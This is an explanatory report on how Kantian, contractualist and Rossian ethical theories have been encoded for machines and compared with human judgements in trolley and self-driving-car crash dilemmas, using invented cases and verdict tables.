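# Measuring how far Kantian, contractualist and prima facie duty systems agree with human moral judgement in dilemmas

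## The theories, the dilemmas and what agreement means

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines' choices reflect moral considerations. Researchers often turn an existing philosophical theory into a procedure that a computer can run, then apply it to dilemmas, such as that of a car that can no longer stop and will hit somebody whichever way it steers. They ask people about the same dilemmas and count how often the answers match. This report covers the theories of Immanuel Kant, the contractualists John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, and W. D. Ross. All of these theories limit what one may do to a person for the benefit of others, which makes them harder to program than a rule that adds up lives.

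### Why researchers compare machines with people

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, wanted ethics in a form that a computer can use, both to keep increasingly autonomous machines from doing harm and to make ethical theory more precise. They also wanted to address the unsolved problem of how to decide when several duties conflict. They wrote that a usable theory must not imply that the same act is both right and wrong, must give an answer in any dilemma, and must be something people can follow. Its answers must also agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists.

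Their first program, Jeremy, shows how that last requirement works as a test. Jeremy used a simple form of utilitarianism, in which the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. For each person and each possible act, the user enters how much pleasure or displeasure to expect (from 2 down to −2) and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for each act and recommends the act with the highest total. A severe and very likely displeasure for one person counts as −1.6, and an equally likely great pleasure for someone else cancels it. Anderson and colleagues thought the theory was consistent and complete, but they gave it up because it could justify killing one person to save five, which most ethicists find wrong.

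Human answers can also be used in place of a moral theory. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, describes how some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, a very large online survey of crash dilemmas, later proposed automating such decisions by aggregating people's opinions, because no principles were universally accepted. LaCroix objects that this treats survey data as moral facts. A machine that scores well on such a benchmark agrees on average with the people surveyed, who may be wrong. The score can still measure opinion, but the objection applies when a researcher or manufacturer uses it to call the machine ethical.

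A *framework* is a moral theory made precise enough to give an answer for a described case. Its *encoding* is the set of rules and case descriptions that make it precise, and one theory can have several encodings that give different answers. A framework's *verdict* is its answer, which is either the option to take or the options that are permissible. The *reference group* is the people whose judgements the verdicts are compared with, who might be a handful of ethicists or a national sample.

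### Three theories and a counting rule

Kant (1724–1804) held that morality rests on a *categorical imperative*, a command that binds every rational being whatever that being happens to want. He stated it in several ways. The universal law formula concerns the agent's *maxim*, a personal policy of the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* treats the formula as a procedure with four steps:

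1. State the maxim.
2. Recast it as a law of nature by which everyone acts in this way.
3. Ask whether the maxim is even conceivable in a world with that law.
4. If it is, ask whether one could rationally will to act on it there.

In Kant's best-known example, somebody gets money by making a promise they don't intend to keep. If everyone did this, and everyone knew it, nobody would take anyone's word, so there would be no practice of promising to exploit. The maxim fails at step 3, and the resulting duty allows no exceptions for inclination. A maxim of never helping anyone passes step 3 but fails step 4, which leaves a looser duty to help sometimes and to some extent.

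The humanity formula requires agents to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. It permits using people in ways to which they could consent, as when a passenger uses a taxi driver and pays the agreed price. Kant claimed that his formulas were equivalent, though commentators disagree about the sense in which they are. On the most straightforward reading, they generate the same duties. A programmer cannot assume this, because one formula needs a maxim as its input and the other needs facts about how an act uses the people it affects. Two faithful encodings of Kant may therefore return different verdicts on the same crash.

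Contractualists derive moral principles from an agreement among people who count as equals. In Rawls's version, the parties choose behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about economics and psychology but nothing about their own talents, wealth, religion or social position, so nobody can tilt the principles in their own favour. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would accept economic inequalities only when these are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he designed the device for the basic structure of a society: its constitution, its economic system and the family. Using it to decide how a car should steer extends Rawls's theory, and anyone who does so has to decide what the road users behind the veil know about crashes.

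In Scanlon's version, there is no veil of ignorance, so people know who they are. An act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains reasonable rejection by comparing the burdens on individuals. If a principle burdens one person but every alternative would burden somebody else more, the first person cannot reasonably reject it. People can object only on their own behalf and cannot combine their complaints. In one of Scanlon's examples, sparing an innocent person from electric shocks means interrupting a televised sporting event for millions of viewers. However many viewers are disappointed, their complaints do not add up to an objection as strong as that one person's. Burdens can also include things other than losses of well-being. For example, a person can object to the disrespect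 in a principle that distributes benefits by race, even if a lottery would have left him just as badly off.

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, thought both Kant and the utilitarians too simple. He proposed a list of *prima facie duties*, each of which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Some rest on the agent's own past acts (keeping promises, repairing wrongs) and some on what others have done for the agent (gratitude). The rest are justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence, the duty not to injure others. Ross called non-maleficence more binding than beneficence, and wrote that we should not in general think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. He gave no formula for resolving conflicts between duties. The agent studies the situation until he forms a considered opinion about which duty weighs most, and Ross added that this is never more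 than an opinion. Anderson and colleagues warned that a person could then defend almost any act by declaring the duty behind it the most important.

Ross also treated the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as the data of ethics, just as sense perceptions are the data of a natural science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010). He would discard a conviction only when it clashed with others that stood up better to reflection. So if a framework built on Ross disagrees with careful people, the disagreement is evidence against the framework. A Kantian need not accept that, because Kant grounded the categorical imperative in reason and did not test it by surveying opinion.

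The baseline for comparison with these three theories is the *count rule*, which picks the option with fewer expected deaths. It simplifies what Jeremy computed by leaving out pleasure and injury. If a Kantian program and the count rule give the same verdict on every case in a study, the program's agreement with respondents is no evidence that people think like Kantians.

### From the trolley to the car

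Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, in a discussion of abortion, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed it in much more detail. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say they would pull the switch. In a second case, the only way to save the five is to push a person onto the track to block the trolley. This seems wrong to most people, although the number of deaths is the same. Foot's explanation was that duties not to harm typically outweigh duties to help. Philosophers have since varied the cases one feature at a time to find which feature changes people's intuitions.

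The trolley cases were meant to explain a pattern in people's reactions. LaCroix says the proper conclusion of such an exercise is conditional: if your intuitions are roughly these, then this analysis explains why. Engineers had a more practical concern. However rare unavoidable crashes may be, a vehicle that meets one will do something, and somebody must have programmed or trained it beforehand. Writers on autonomous vehicles therefore adopted the structure of the trolley cases and added features of road traffic, such as passengers, barriers and traffic lights.

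LaCroix argues that validating a machine with dilemmas is a category mistake because dilemmas are designed to have no right answer. A footnote allows an exception if somebody had established the correct moral theory, such as a utilitarian calculus. A weaker form of that exception is enough for comparing frameworks. A dilemma can have a right answer under a stated theory, whether or not the theory is true, and a programmer can get that answer wrong.

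### Five crash cases

The cases in the table are invented for illustration and do not come from any study. In each, the car cannot stop and has only two options.

| Case | The car stays in its lane | The car swerves | Expected deaths (stay / swerve) | Count rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two pedestrians die | One pedestrian who was not in danger dies | 2 / 1 | Swerve |
| B | Two pedestrians die | The car hits a wall and its only passenger dies | 2 / 1 | Swerve |
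| C | One pedestrian has a 10% chance of survival; five others are unharmed | The one is unharmed; each of the five has an 11% chance of survival | 0.90 / 4.45 | Stay |
| D | Two pedestrians die | The car hits one bystander, whose body stops it before it reaches the two | 2 / at most 1 | Swerve |
| E | One pedestrian crossing against the light dies | One pedestrian on the pavement dies | 1 / 1 | Tie |

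In Case A, one side has more people, and the only reason to stay on course is that swerving endangers somebody who was safe. The count rule gives that reason no weight, while Ross treats it as serious, though it might not be decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ross quotes his later remark that avoiding evil to anyone is more pressing than doing good to everyone, except when the good very substantially outweighs the evil. Anyone encoding Ross's theory would have to decide whether two lives against one meets that exception.

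Case B keeps the same numbers, but the one person is now the car's passenger, who chose to travel and benefits from the journey. Respondents who imagine sitting in the car are considering self-sacrifice, while those who imagine standing on the kerb are considering whether a machine may sacrifice the person it carries. The two groups could reasonably answer differently.

Case C is especially hard for theories that refuse to add complaints together, because they let a tiny difference in individual risk outweigh a large difference in expected deaths. If the car stays, one person faces a 90% risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 0.9. If it swerves, five people each face an 89% risk, so the expected number is 5 × 0.89 = 4.45. A rule that considers only the worst-off person still requires swerving, because an 11% chance of survival is better than a 10% chance. A strict one-by-one comparison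 of complaints gives the same result, because the lone pedestrian's objection to staying is stronger than any single objection to swerving, by one percentage point.

If the bystander dies, Case D has the same toll as Case A, but the victim plays a different causal role. In A the two pedestrians would be saved even if the other pedestrian were not there, while in D the plan works only because the bystander's body is in the way. Case D resembles Thomson's Loop, in which the side track bends back towards the five, so the trolley spares them only if it hits the one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism, Scanlon, like most philosophers who discuss Loop, thinks turning the trolley is permissible. The entry also cites 2012 work by Liao and colleagues, which found that people's intuitions about such cases vary considerably with how the case is presented,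 so a single set of human answers to Case D is an unreliable standard.

Case E has one death on each side, so the count rule favours neither choice. Staying in lane kills the pedestrian who was breaking a traffic rule, but it also follows a *course-keeping rule*, on which the vehicle always stays in its lane. If most people choose to stay, they may be holding the pedestrian's fault against him, or they may dislike swerving onto a pavement. To tell these apart, a researcher would need an otherwise identical case in which the pedestrian crosses on green.

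### Same choice, same permission, same reasons

"The framework agrees with people" can mean at least three things, and the measured agreement can vary widely depending on which is meant. Suppose a researcher gives Case A to 100 people and requires them to pick an option. Eighty choose to swerve and twenty choose to stay. The count rule also selects swerving, so it matches the choice of 80% of them.

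The researcher then asks the same people which options are morally permissible. Sixty answer that both are, twenty-five that only swerving is, and fifteen that only staying is. This is consistent with their first answers, because a person can think both options permissible and still have to pick one. The count rule requires swerving in Case A, so it agrees with only 25% of respondents on this question. A framework that permits either option agrees with 60%, though it gave no single answer to the first question. Neither question gives the one correct measure of agreement, so a study that reports agreement should also state the question.

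It is harder to observe whether people share the same reasons. Of the eighty who swerve, some may be counting lives, and others may have pictured a friend among the two pedestrians. How much this matters depends on the theory. On Scanlon's view, whether an act is permissible is separate from the agent's motive. A doctor may give a suffering, dying patient the only drug that relieves the pain, if the patient wants it, even though it will kill. The act remains permissible even if the doctor is motivated by an inheritance. Motive matters more in Kant's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kant, someone who does the dutiful thing out of self-interest conforms to duty only by accident, and the act has no moral worth.

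Derek Parfit claimed that rule consequentialism (the view that we should follow the principles with the best results), contractualism and the best interpretation of Kant forbid the same acts. If he was right, choices and permissibility judgements could not show which of the three a person or a program was following, and only the reasons behind them could. However, Parfit reached this result by altering contractualism to let people reject a principle on impersonal grounds, including the total good it produces. That change removes the restriction that makes Case C awkward for Scanlon. Verdicts can still provide evidence about which of the unaltered theories a person or a program is following.

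### Predicting a population and applying a theory

*Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) defines a related distinction formally. The paper is about evaluating large language models, but its definitions fit any system that returns moral judgements. Let *q* be a moral question, *π* a population and *j* a judgement. The *value problem* is to predict P(*j* | *q*, *π*), the distribution of that population's judgements on that question. The *norm problem* is to produce a judgement together with a justification *r*, where *r* is a valid derivation of the judgement from the principles of a theory *T*, applied to the morally relevant features of *q*.

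Kierans and colleagues hold that the two problems are independent, as Case D illustrates. Suppose that 55 of 100 people would swerve and 45 would stay. A system trained on thousands of survey answers to similar cases predicts 55% and 45%, so it has solved the value problem perfectly for this question. When the system is asked to justify a verdict under Kant's humanity formula, its answer is that the car should swerve because two lives outweigh one. Many of the 55 may well have reasoned this way, but the answer is not derived from the humanity formula, which does not involve weighing lives.

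A second system was built without survey data and reasons from the humanity formula. If the car swerved, it would steer into the bystander so that his body would stop it. He has not agreed to this and, on the system's encoding, could not be expected to. Swerving would therefore treat him merely as a means, so the car must not swerve. Each step follows from the ones before, but the system predicts the population's answers poorly because it puts all its weight on an answer that only 45 people gave. A researcher who looked only at the agreement rate would rank this system below the first, even if the aim had been to build a Kantian machine.

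The second system's success depends on what someone wrote in the case description. If the description lists only the number of deaths on each side and omits the use of a body, the system cannot distinguish Case D from Case A or start the derivation. Kierans and colleagues count identifying morally relevant features among the unsolved problems. They also point out that no shared dataset links theories to particular rules, so each group that builds a test writes its own version of Kant's or Scanlon's theory, and a model may do well on one version and badly on another.

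Their proposed remedy includes datasets in which experts record how norms apply. These still depend on human judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a derivation is valid, and two Kantians may disagree about whether the bystander is used *merely* as a means. The two problems are even more closely linked under Ross's theory. He left the weighing of duties to considered opinion, so his theory doesn't give programmers the definite rule they need for conflicts. Anderson and colleagues used machine learning to derive one from cases on which ethicists had reached a consensus. The principle behind such a system's verdicts is therefore itself a summary of what certain people judged.

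## Deriving and testing verdicts from Kantian ethics

Kant's theory looks easier to program than Ross's, because Kant offered a formal test and Ross did not. Singh (2022) adds in *Automated Kantian Ethics* that a program needs fewer facts about the world to test the form of a principle than to trace an act's consequences for everybody it affects. But researchers have built several procedures on Kant's work, and these give different verdicts on the crash cases. Anyone who reports that people accept or reject "the Kantian answer" therefore has to say which procedure produced it.

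### Universal law in a theorem prover

*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers three ways for a machine to apply the categorical imperative. Under "mere consistency", the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts. Under "commonsense practical reasoning", it draws provisional conclusions that new information can overturn. Under "coherency", it deliberates roughly as a person revises a body of beliefs. *Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that a plain consistency test may be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves.

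Powers did not give the details of a formalization. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) still called the universal law formula an open problem and worked on the humanity formula instead. Singh took up the universal law formula four years later.

Singh writes a maxim as a triple (*C*, *A*, *G*), meaning "in circumstances *C*, do act *A* for goal *G*". The program then applies a version of Kant's test that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends:

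1. Suppose that everyone wills the maxim, so that each person does *A* whenever *C* holds.
2. Ask whether the maxim is still effective in that world. It is effective if *G* comes about when the agent wills the maxim, and not otherwise.
3. If it is no longer effective, prohibit it.

This test replaces the question of whether the universalised maxim is conceivable. It is hard to condemn killing on grounds of conceivability, because killing would remain possible however many people did it. Singh's example is a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. If every mother did this, her own mother might have killed her as an infant, so she could not count on being alive to sleep, and the maxim would defeat its own goal.

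Singh added the rule as an axiom to a deontic logic (a logic of obligation and permission) in Isabelle, a program that constructs and checks proofs. The axiom made the logic inconsistent when a maxim's circumstances contained its act or goal, as in "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". The final version therefore excludes such maxims.

The first dilemma Singh tried was the difference between lies and jokes. Both involve saying something false, and both of the program's proofs use the assumption that if everyone uttered a given falsehood, nobody would believe it. A liar's goal requires somebody to believe the falsehood, so it fails in the universalised world and lying is prohibited. Joking is permissible because a joker's goal doesn't require belief.

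The second dilemma is an old objection to Kant. Bill, who intends to murder Sara, comes to your door and asks whether she is at home. Critics say that universal law forbids you to lie even to him. Korsgaard answers that Bill must be hiding his purpose, so you are lying to a liar, and that this maxim passes the universal law test. Isabelle proves the lie permissible. But according to a comment in the code, the common-sense assumptions supplied for the case are too weak to generate a prohibition, and the proof does not use them. The lie is permitted because no premise rules it out, and the proof does not depend on Korsgaard's point about what liars believe.

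Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, such as whether obligations ever contradict one another and whether the logic can prohibit both natural acts (killing) and conventional ones (promising falsely). The new formalization passed all eight, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two, and the logic on its own passed none. Singh checked the program against the tests while developing it, which makes its perfect score weaker evidence of faithfulness. The tests involved no human respondents, so the results bear only on the norm problem, that of applying a theory correctly.

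The paper opens with a crash much like Case B, in which a car can kill three pedestrians or its one passenger, but Singh never runs that case. Working through the five cases by hand shows what would probably happen. In Case A, one possible maxim is "When my car cannot stop and fewer people are in its other path, I will swerve in order to save the larger group". If every driver did this, swerving would still save the larger group, so the maxim passes. "When my car cannot stop, I will stay in my lane in order to spare people who were not in danger" passes for the same reason, so the test permits both options without selecting between them.

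Similar pairs of maxims pass in the other cases, even in Case D, where the bystander's body would stop the car however many drivers used the manoeuvre. A programmer could reverse the verdict in Case D by adding the fact that bystanders would learn to keep away from roads. There would then be nobody to hit, so the maxim would defeat itself, but most people would not give that as their reason for sparing the bystander.

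The wording of the goal can also change the result. In Case B, "I will stay in my lane in order to keep my passenger from hitting a wall" passes. If the car does the same thing but the stated goal is to make the passenger secure in his life, the maxim fails, much as the sleepless mother's does. The passenger is also a pedestrian on most days, and he would be less safe on foot if every car put its own passengers first.

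Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, builds on this work and derives the contradiction from the agent's own will. In one example, a job candidate plans to murder a rival to get the job and keep it securely. If everyone did this, somebody else who wanted the job would murder her. She therefore wills both that murder is a means of securing the job and that it is not. The proof needs the background facts that murdering a rival secures the job only if nobody murders her, and that another person wants the job. Without the second fact the contradiction disappears, so this kind of program may permit an act only because it lacks a relevant fact.

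Olson also leaves circumstances out of the maxim, whereas Singh includes them. Olson omits them so that a maxim can't be tailored to one person. Otherwise, John Doe could adopt the maxim of lying for easy money whenever his name is John Doe, and it would pass because so few people could act on it. But without circumstances, a maxim about a crash can't include the fact that the car cannot stop. Olson and Singh both admit that a person still has to supply the maxims. Olson points out that "karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of a murder, and that the program might permit the act under that description.

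### When the plan needs the victim

Lindner and Bentzen ask how an action affects people instead of using maxims. Their program takes a list of possible actions and consequences, equations connecting them, the goals of each action, the people who matter morally (including the agent), and a record of which events help or harm which people. They say one event causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first.

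A person *p* is treated as an end if at least one goal of the action benefits *p* and no goal harms *p*. Lindner and Bentzen give two definitions of being treated as a means. Under Reading 1, the action must lead to something that affects *p* and that in turn causes one of the goals. Under Reading 2, it is enough that some direct consequence of the action affects *p*, whether or not it contributes to a goal. The rule is then that an action is permissible if, for every person *p*,

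Means(*p*) → End(*p*).

In other words, everyone whom the action treats as a means must also be among those it aims to benefit.

In Case D, for example, the two pedestrians would die without the collision, so the collision counts as a cause of the goal. It harms the bystander, and no goal benefits him, so both readings forbid swerving.

In Case A, the third pedestrian's death contributes nothing to the goal, so Reading 1 permits swerving, as Lindner and Bentzen found for the standard trolley case. Reading 2 forbids it, because his death is a direct consequence of swerving and the plan doesn't benefit him. Each reading gives the same verdict in Case B as in Case A. Reading 2 would even forbid a driver from choosing to hit the wall, because the formula also covers the agent's own person and saving two strangers doesn't benefit him.

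Whether the program permits staying in lane depends on how the programmer models it. In Lindner and Bentzen's example, Bob lets Alice drown. Their equation makes her death depend on the accident and the absence of a rescue, and refraining has no goals, so it is permissible on both readings. Staying in lane is also permissible if a programmer models it this way. But a car's controller chooses to hold the wheel steady as much as it chooses to turn it. If the programmer instead writes the two deaths as consequences of an action called "stay", Reading 2 forbids both options in Case A. This version therefore fails Anderson and colleagues' requirement that a theory give an answer in every dilemma.

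The verdict also depends just as much on whether the model attaches the harm to the action or to its result. Their trolley model attaches it to the person's death, but their models of suicide and false promising attach the effect to the action itself. If a programmer attached the harm to the action in Case A, swerving would both harm the pedestrian and cause the goal, so even Reading 1 would forbid it.

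Lindner and Bentzen's rule allows Bob to let Alice drown, so they add a "meritorious principle", which requires the agent to choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Under Reading 1 this changes Case A from "either" to "swerve", which is also the count rule's verdict. But the principle counts the people an action aims to help, not the people who die. In Case E, if staying has no goals, swerving has one beneficiary and staying has none, so the car mounts the pavement to save someone who crossed against the light. If the programmer gives staying the goal of protecting the person on the pavement, the two actions tie and the car can choose at random.

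Case C can't be entered as written because the model's variables are either true or false, so they can't represent an 11% chance of survival.

### Duties that a state may enforce

Ava Thomas Wright starts from Kant's philosophy of law. Kant separated duties of right, which a state may enforce, from duties of virtue, which it may not, because nobody can force another person to act for ethical reasons. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* proposes that programmers deal only with duties of right, which concern outward conduct. Somebody who honours a contract purely from fear of a lawsuit has still done everything the legal duty requires. A machine can fulfil such a duty whether or not it can have motives.

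Wright uses the distinction to explain why people judge some trolley cases differently from others. Someone who pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley violates a duty of right towards him to help five others, which is only a duty of virtue. A trolley driver choosing between two occupied tracks will kill somebody either way, so two duties of right conflict. Wright argues that the state cannot rightfully enforce either duty while the conflict lasts, since nobody could consent to contradictory commands. A legislature or court has to settle the conflict and may settle it either way, but until it does, the driver may, strictly speaking, take either track.

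Such conflicts can arise from ordinary rules. In one of Wright's examples, a town requires drivers to stop at stop signs and forbids stopping in front of military bases, and then an agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright argues that a logic of law should expose such conflicts so that the duties can be qualified explicitly. *Rightful Machines* proposes answer set programming, a form of logic programming whose rules can have exceptions, as a workable way to do this on a machine. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* leans towards logics of belief revision, which make each change to a legal rule explicit.

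The same paper shows how the law can reverse a verdict. Five people are crossing an interstate highway, which is generally illegal, and a self-driving car can hit them or swerve into a motorcyclist. In a state with strict liability, where fault does not matter, the manufacturer would owe compensation for five deaths or one, so it will program the car to swerve. In a state where contributory negligence bars claims, the manufacturer would owe nothing for the five, so it will program the car to continue ahead. Wright considers both states' rules legitimate. But the example is a forecast of how companies will limit their costs, and a reader could accept it without thinking that either manufacturer did what Kant's principles require.

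This approach gives no enforceable verdict in Cases A, B and C until the law provides one. The same seems to be true of Case D, because the car threatens the two pedestrians, much as the trolley driver threatens the people on the track. Lindner and Bentzen decide Case D on the ground that the plan uses the bystander's body, but that fact has no obvious role in Wright's argument. Case E differs because Wright allows that fault can give one side a superior right and so remove the conflict. If it does so here, the car should stay in its lane and spare the person on the pavement.

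### Keeping the car in its lane

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler encoding. It describes staying on course as a universal duty and labels it the correct Kantian action in every crash.

This rule is hard to derive from the universal law formula. Every car could stay in its lane, so the maxim passes the test, but this shows only that staying is permissible. In Olson's logic, an act is obligatory only if omitting it is impermissible. Swerving to save the larger group also passes the test, so staying is not obligatory.

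Reading 2 of the humanity formula comes closer. If a programmer models staying on course as refraining from action, it gives the same verdicts as the course-keeping rule in Cases A, B, D and E. When the next lane is empty, however, Reading 2 permits the car to swerve because this would harm nobody, while the course-keeping rule requires it to stay on course and run over two people.

The verdicts in the table were derived by hand from the published definitions for the invented cases. The derivations assume maxims like those above, treat staying as refraining, and leave out the meritorious principle.

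| Case | Universal law | Humanity formula, Reading 1 | Humanity formula, Reading 2 | Duties of right | Course-keeping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both permitted | Both permitted | Stay | None until the law decides | Stay |
| B | Both permitted | Both permitted | Stay | None until the law decides | Stay |
| C | Both permitted | None (no probabilities) | None (no probabilities) | None until the law decides | Stay |
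| D | Both permitted | Stay | Stay | None until the law decides | Stay |
| E | Both permitted | Both permitted | Stay | Stay if the law counts fault; otherwise none | Stay |

Only the course-keeping rule picks an option in all five cases, because it ignores their details. That makes it convenient for a programmer who needs one label per scenario. The universal law and humanity formulas, which Kant thought equivalent, give different verdicts in Case D, at least as these researchers have encoded them. The humanity formula does not let the car use the bystander's body, which universal law allows.

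### The Ethical Decision Head study

Mbrice and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose between staying, swerving left and swerving right when braking could not prevent a collision. They wrote 200 scenarios, used 160 for training and kept 40 for testing. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers giving features such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians stood in each direction. In every scenario, the Kantian label was "stay" and the utilitarian label was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians. The utilitarian label was "stay" in 60 scenarios, "left" in 100 and "right" in 40, so the two sets of labels agreed in 30% of scenarios.

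The main experiment used reinforcement learning from human feedback. Two people compared pairs of manoeuvres and said which was more ethically appropriate. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences, and the first network learned to choose actions that the reward model scored highly. These learned preferences made up 70% of the reward, and fixed safety constraints made up the rest. Both raters came from a college population, and neither had studied Kantian or utilitarian theory.

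After training, the network matched the utilitarian label in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human preferences and trained the network directly on a reward from the simulated environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The gap is large, but the two figures may not be strictly comparable, because a peak is the best point on a training curve and 90.3% of 40 is not a whole number. A rule that always swerved left would have matched half of the 200 labels, a higher share than the network matched with human feedback.

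Mbrice and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the raters favoured inaction and self-sacrifice over redirecting harm, and that the network learned this preference accurately. This may explain part of the gap, but the network trained on preferences never chose to swerve left, and it is difficult to think of a moral reason for preferring right to left. The paper's training curves suggest that the reward model overfitted to noise in the ratings. Self-sacrifice is also an odd explanation for low accuracy if the label counts only pedestrians, because a car that sacrificed its passenger to spare pedestrians would often be scored as correct.

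None of this tests Kantian reasoning, because a network can get every Kantian label right by ignoring the scenario and always answering "stay". Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the Kantian condition as a check that their training software worked. They also define a Kantian penalty of −100, switched off by default, for any swerve that hits a pedestrian. It does not penalise swerving into an empty lane, so the paper contains two Kantian encodings that can disagree, and neither distinguishes Case A from Case D.

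The study also doesn't show what the public thinks of Kant. It compares a network trained on two people's preferences with casualty-minimising labels, and a network that fails to minimise casualties isn't necessarily Kantian. To learn whether the raters favoured the course-keeping rule, Mbrice and colleagues would have had to compare the raters' choices directly with "stay". Even then, Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) couldn't measure the match, because it is zero for a rule that never varies. The paper acknowledges that two raters are too few to separate individual quirks from the views of a population.

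### Whether people ask "What if everyone did that?"

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence about the public in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. They studied threshold problems, their term for cases where an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. For example, one fisherman can use a powerful new hook to catch more fish without harming others, but the fishery collapses if enough people use the hook. Someone who looks only at the consequences of the first fisherman's own act has no reason to object to it, but someone who asks what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same does.

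In their first study, participants read short descriptions of four kinds of wrong: harming somebody, being unfair, helping fewer people than one could have, and threshold problems such as overfishing. For each description, they said whether they found each of four explanations of the wrongness convincing. For threshold problems, participants accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses. They accepted the explanation from unfairness in only 32%, the one from harm in 20% and the one from helping more people in 9%. They accepted the "everyone" explanation less often for the other kinds of wrong, in 52% of responses for harms, 33% for failures to help more people and 29% for unfairness. A repeat of the study gave a similar pattern.

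Since the participants were choosing from a list, this shows that they recognised the argument, and not that they would have thought of it themselves. Levine and colleagues therefore built a model of how universalising should affect judgements and tested its predictions:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(*n*)) + β))

Here *n* is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, and U(*n*) is how well things would go if they all did it. U(0) is how well things go if nobody does. The number τ controls how strongly the difference between U(*n*) and U(0) affects the judgement, and β sets how lenient people are when that difference is small. Suppose, for illustration, that τ is 1 and β is 0. The model then predicts that about 95% of people will call the act acceptable if the group would be 3 units better off with all *n* people doing it than with nobody doing it, and about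 5% if the group would be 3 units worse off.

One test concerned a lake with 20 vacationers. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three of them use the new hook, but the fish population will certainly collapse if more than seven do. John wants to use it. Levine and colleagues varied how many others were interested and made clear that those others would not use it, so the consequences of John's act stayed the same. If people judge only by those consequences or by an existing rule, the number interested should not affect their judgements. The researchers report that this experiment ruled out explanations based on outcomes and rules, and that a second ruled out the explanation that people were copying a social norm. They also report evidence of universalising from a study of children aged 4 to 11.

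These participants asked a question similar to Kant's, but they compared how well two imagined worlds would go, which is closer to rule utilitarianism than to looking for a contradiction in the will. The two tests often agree. If everyone uses the hook to catch more fish, there will be no fish to catch, so the maxim fails Singh's test too. But the tests can disagree if only two of the 20 vacationers want the hook. The model of Levine and colleagues predicts that people will find using it acceptable, because only two would ever do so. Singh's program evaluates the maxim as if all 20 used the hook, and prohibits using it unless the maxim's circumstances include wanting the hook.

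Crashes are not threshold problems. In Case A, a single swerve already has its full effect of one death instead of two, and a thousand such swerves would multiply the difference. Asking "What if everyone did that?" gives the same answer as counting the deaths in one crash, so people's answers to Case A can't be used to tell whether they universalised. Levine and colleagues don't claim that universalising is the only or even the main way people judge. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a later review, likewise describes the findings as evidence about threshold problems. The experiments suggest that ordinary people sometimes reason in a recognisably Kantian way, but they don't support any of the Kantian verdicts on crashes.

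### Where the verdicts match common judgement

*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* cites polls in which about 90% of people would turn a trolley towards one person to avoid killing five, and about 90% would not push a man off a footbridge to save the five. Reading 1 of the humanity formula fits both results, because the death on the side track plays no part in saving the five, while the footbridge plan needs the man's body. Of the encodings in the table, it comes nearest to the usual pattern, though it permits turning the trolley without requiring it. Reading 2 and the course-keeping rule forbid turning it, contrary to the large majority's judgement.

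Among the 100 invented respondents to Case A, the course-keeping rule matches the 20 who chose to stay when they had to pick, and the 15 who thought only staying permissible. Universal law and Reading 1 match the 60 who thought both options permissible, but give no verdict when one option must be picked. If a programmer adds the meritorious principle to Reading 1, the combination requires swerving and so scores the same as the count rule on both questions.

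Reading 1 seems further from common sense outside emergencies. Bob gives Alice flowers because her pleasure will cheer up Celia, and he has no interest in pleasing Alice for her own sake. Everyone ends up happier, but Lindner and Bentzen's rule forbids the gift. They add that a passenger must have the taxi driver's earnings among her goals, and that someone fighting off a murderer must aim to keep him out of jail. They did not survey anyone about these verdicts, but most people probably would not agree with them.

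A Kantian can reply that such results count against the encoding, not against Kant's ethics, and in several cases this is clearly right. Lindner and Bentzen say that a correct interpretation of Kant was not their goal, and Olson objects that their rule rests on a subjective notion of what it is to affect someone. The course-keeping rule is not derived from the categorical imperative. Even a serious attempt can go wrong at the first step, which is stating the maxim. Singh describes critics who say that universal law forbids a man to marry a man, since the human race would die out if all men did so. Kantians answer that the critics have the wrong maxim. On their account, the man's maxim is to marry someone he loves in order to share his life with him, and everyone could do that.

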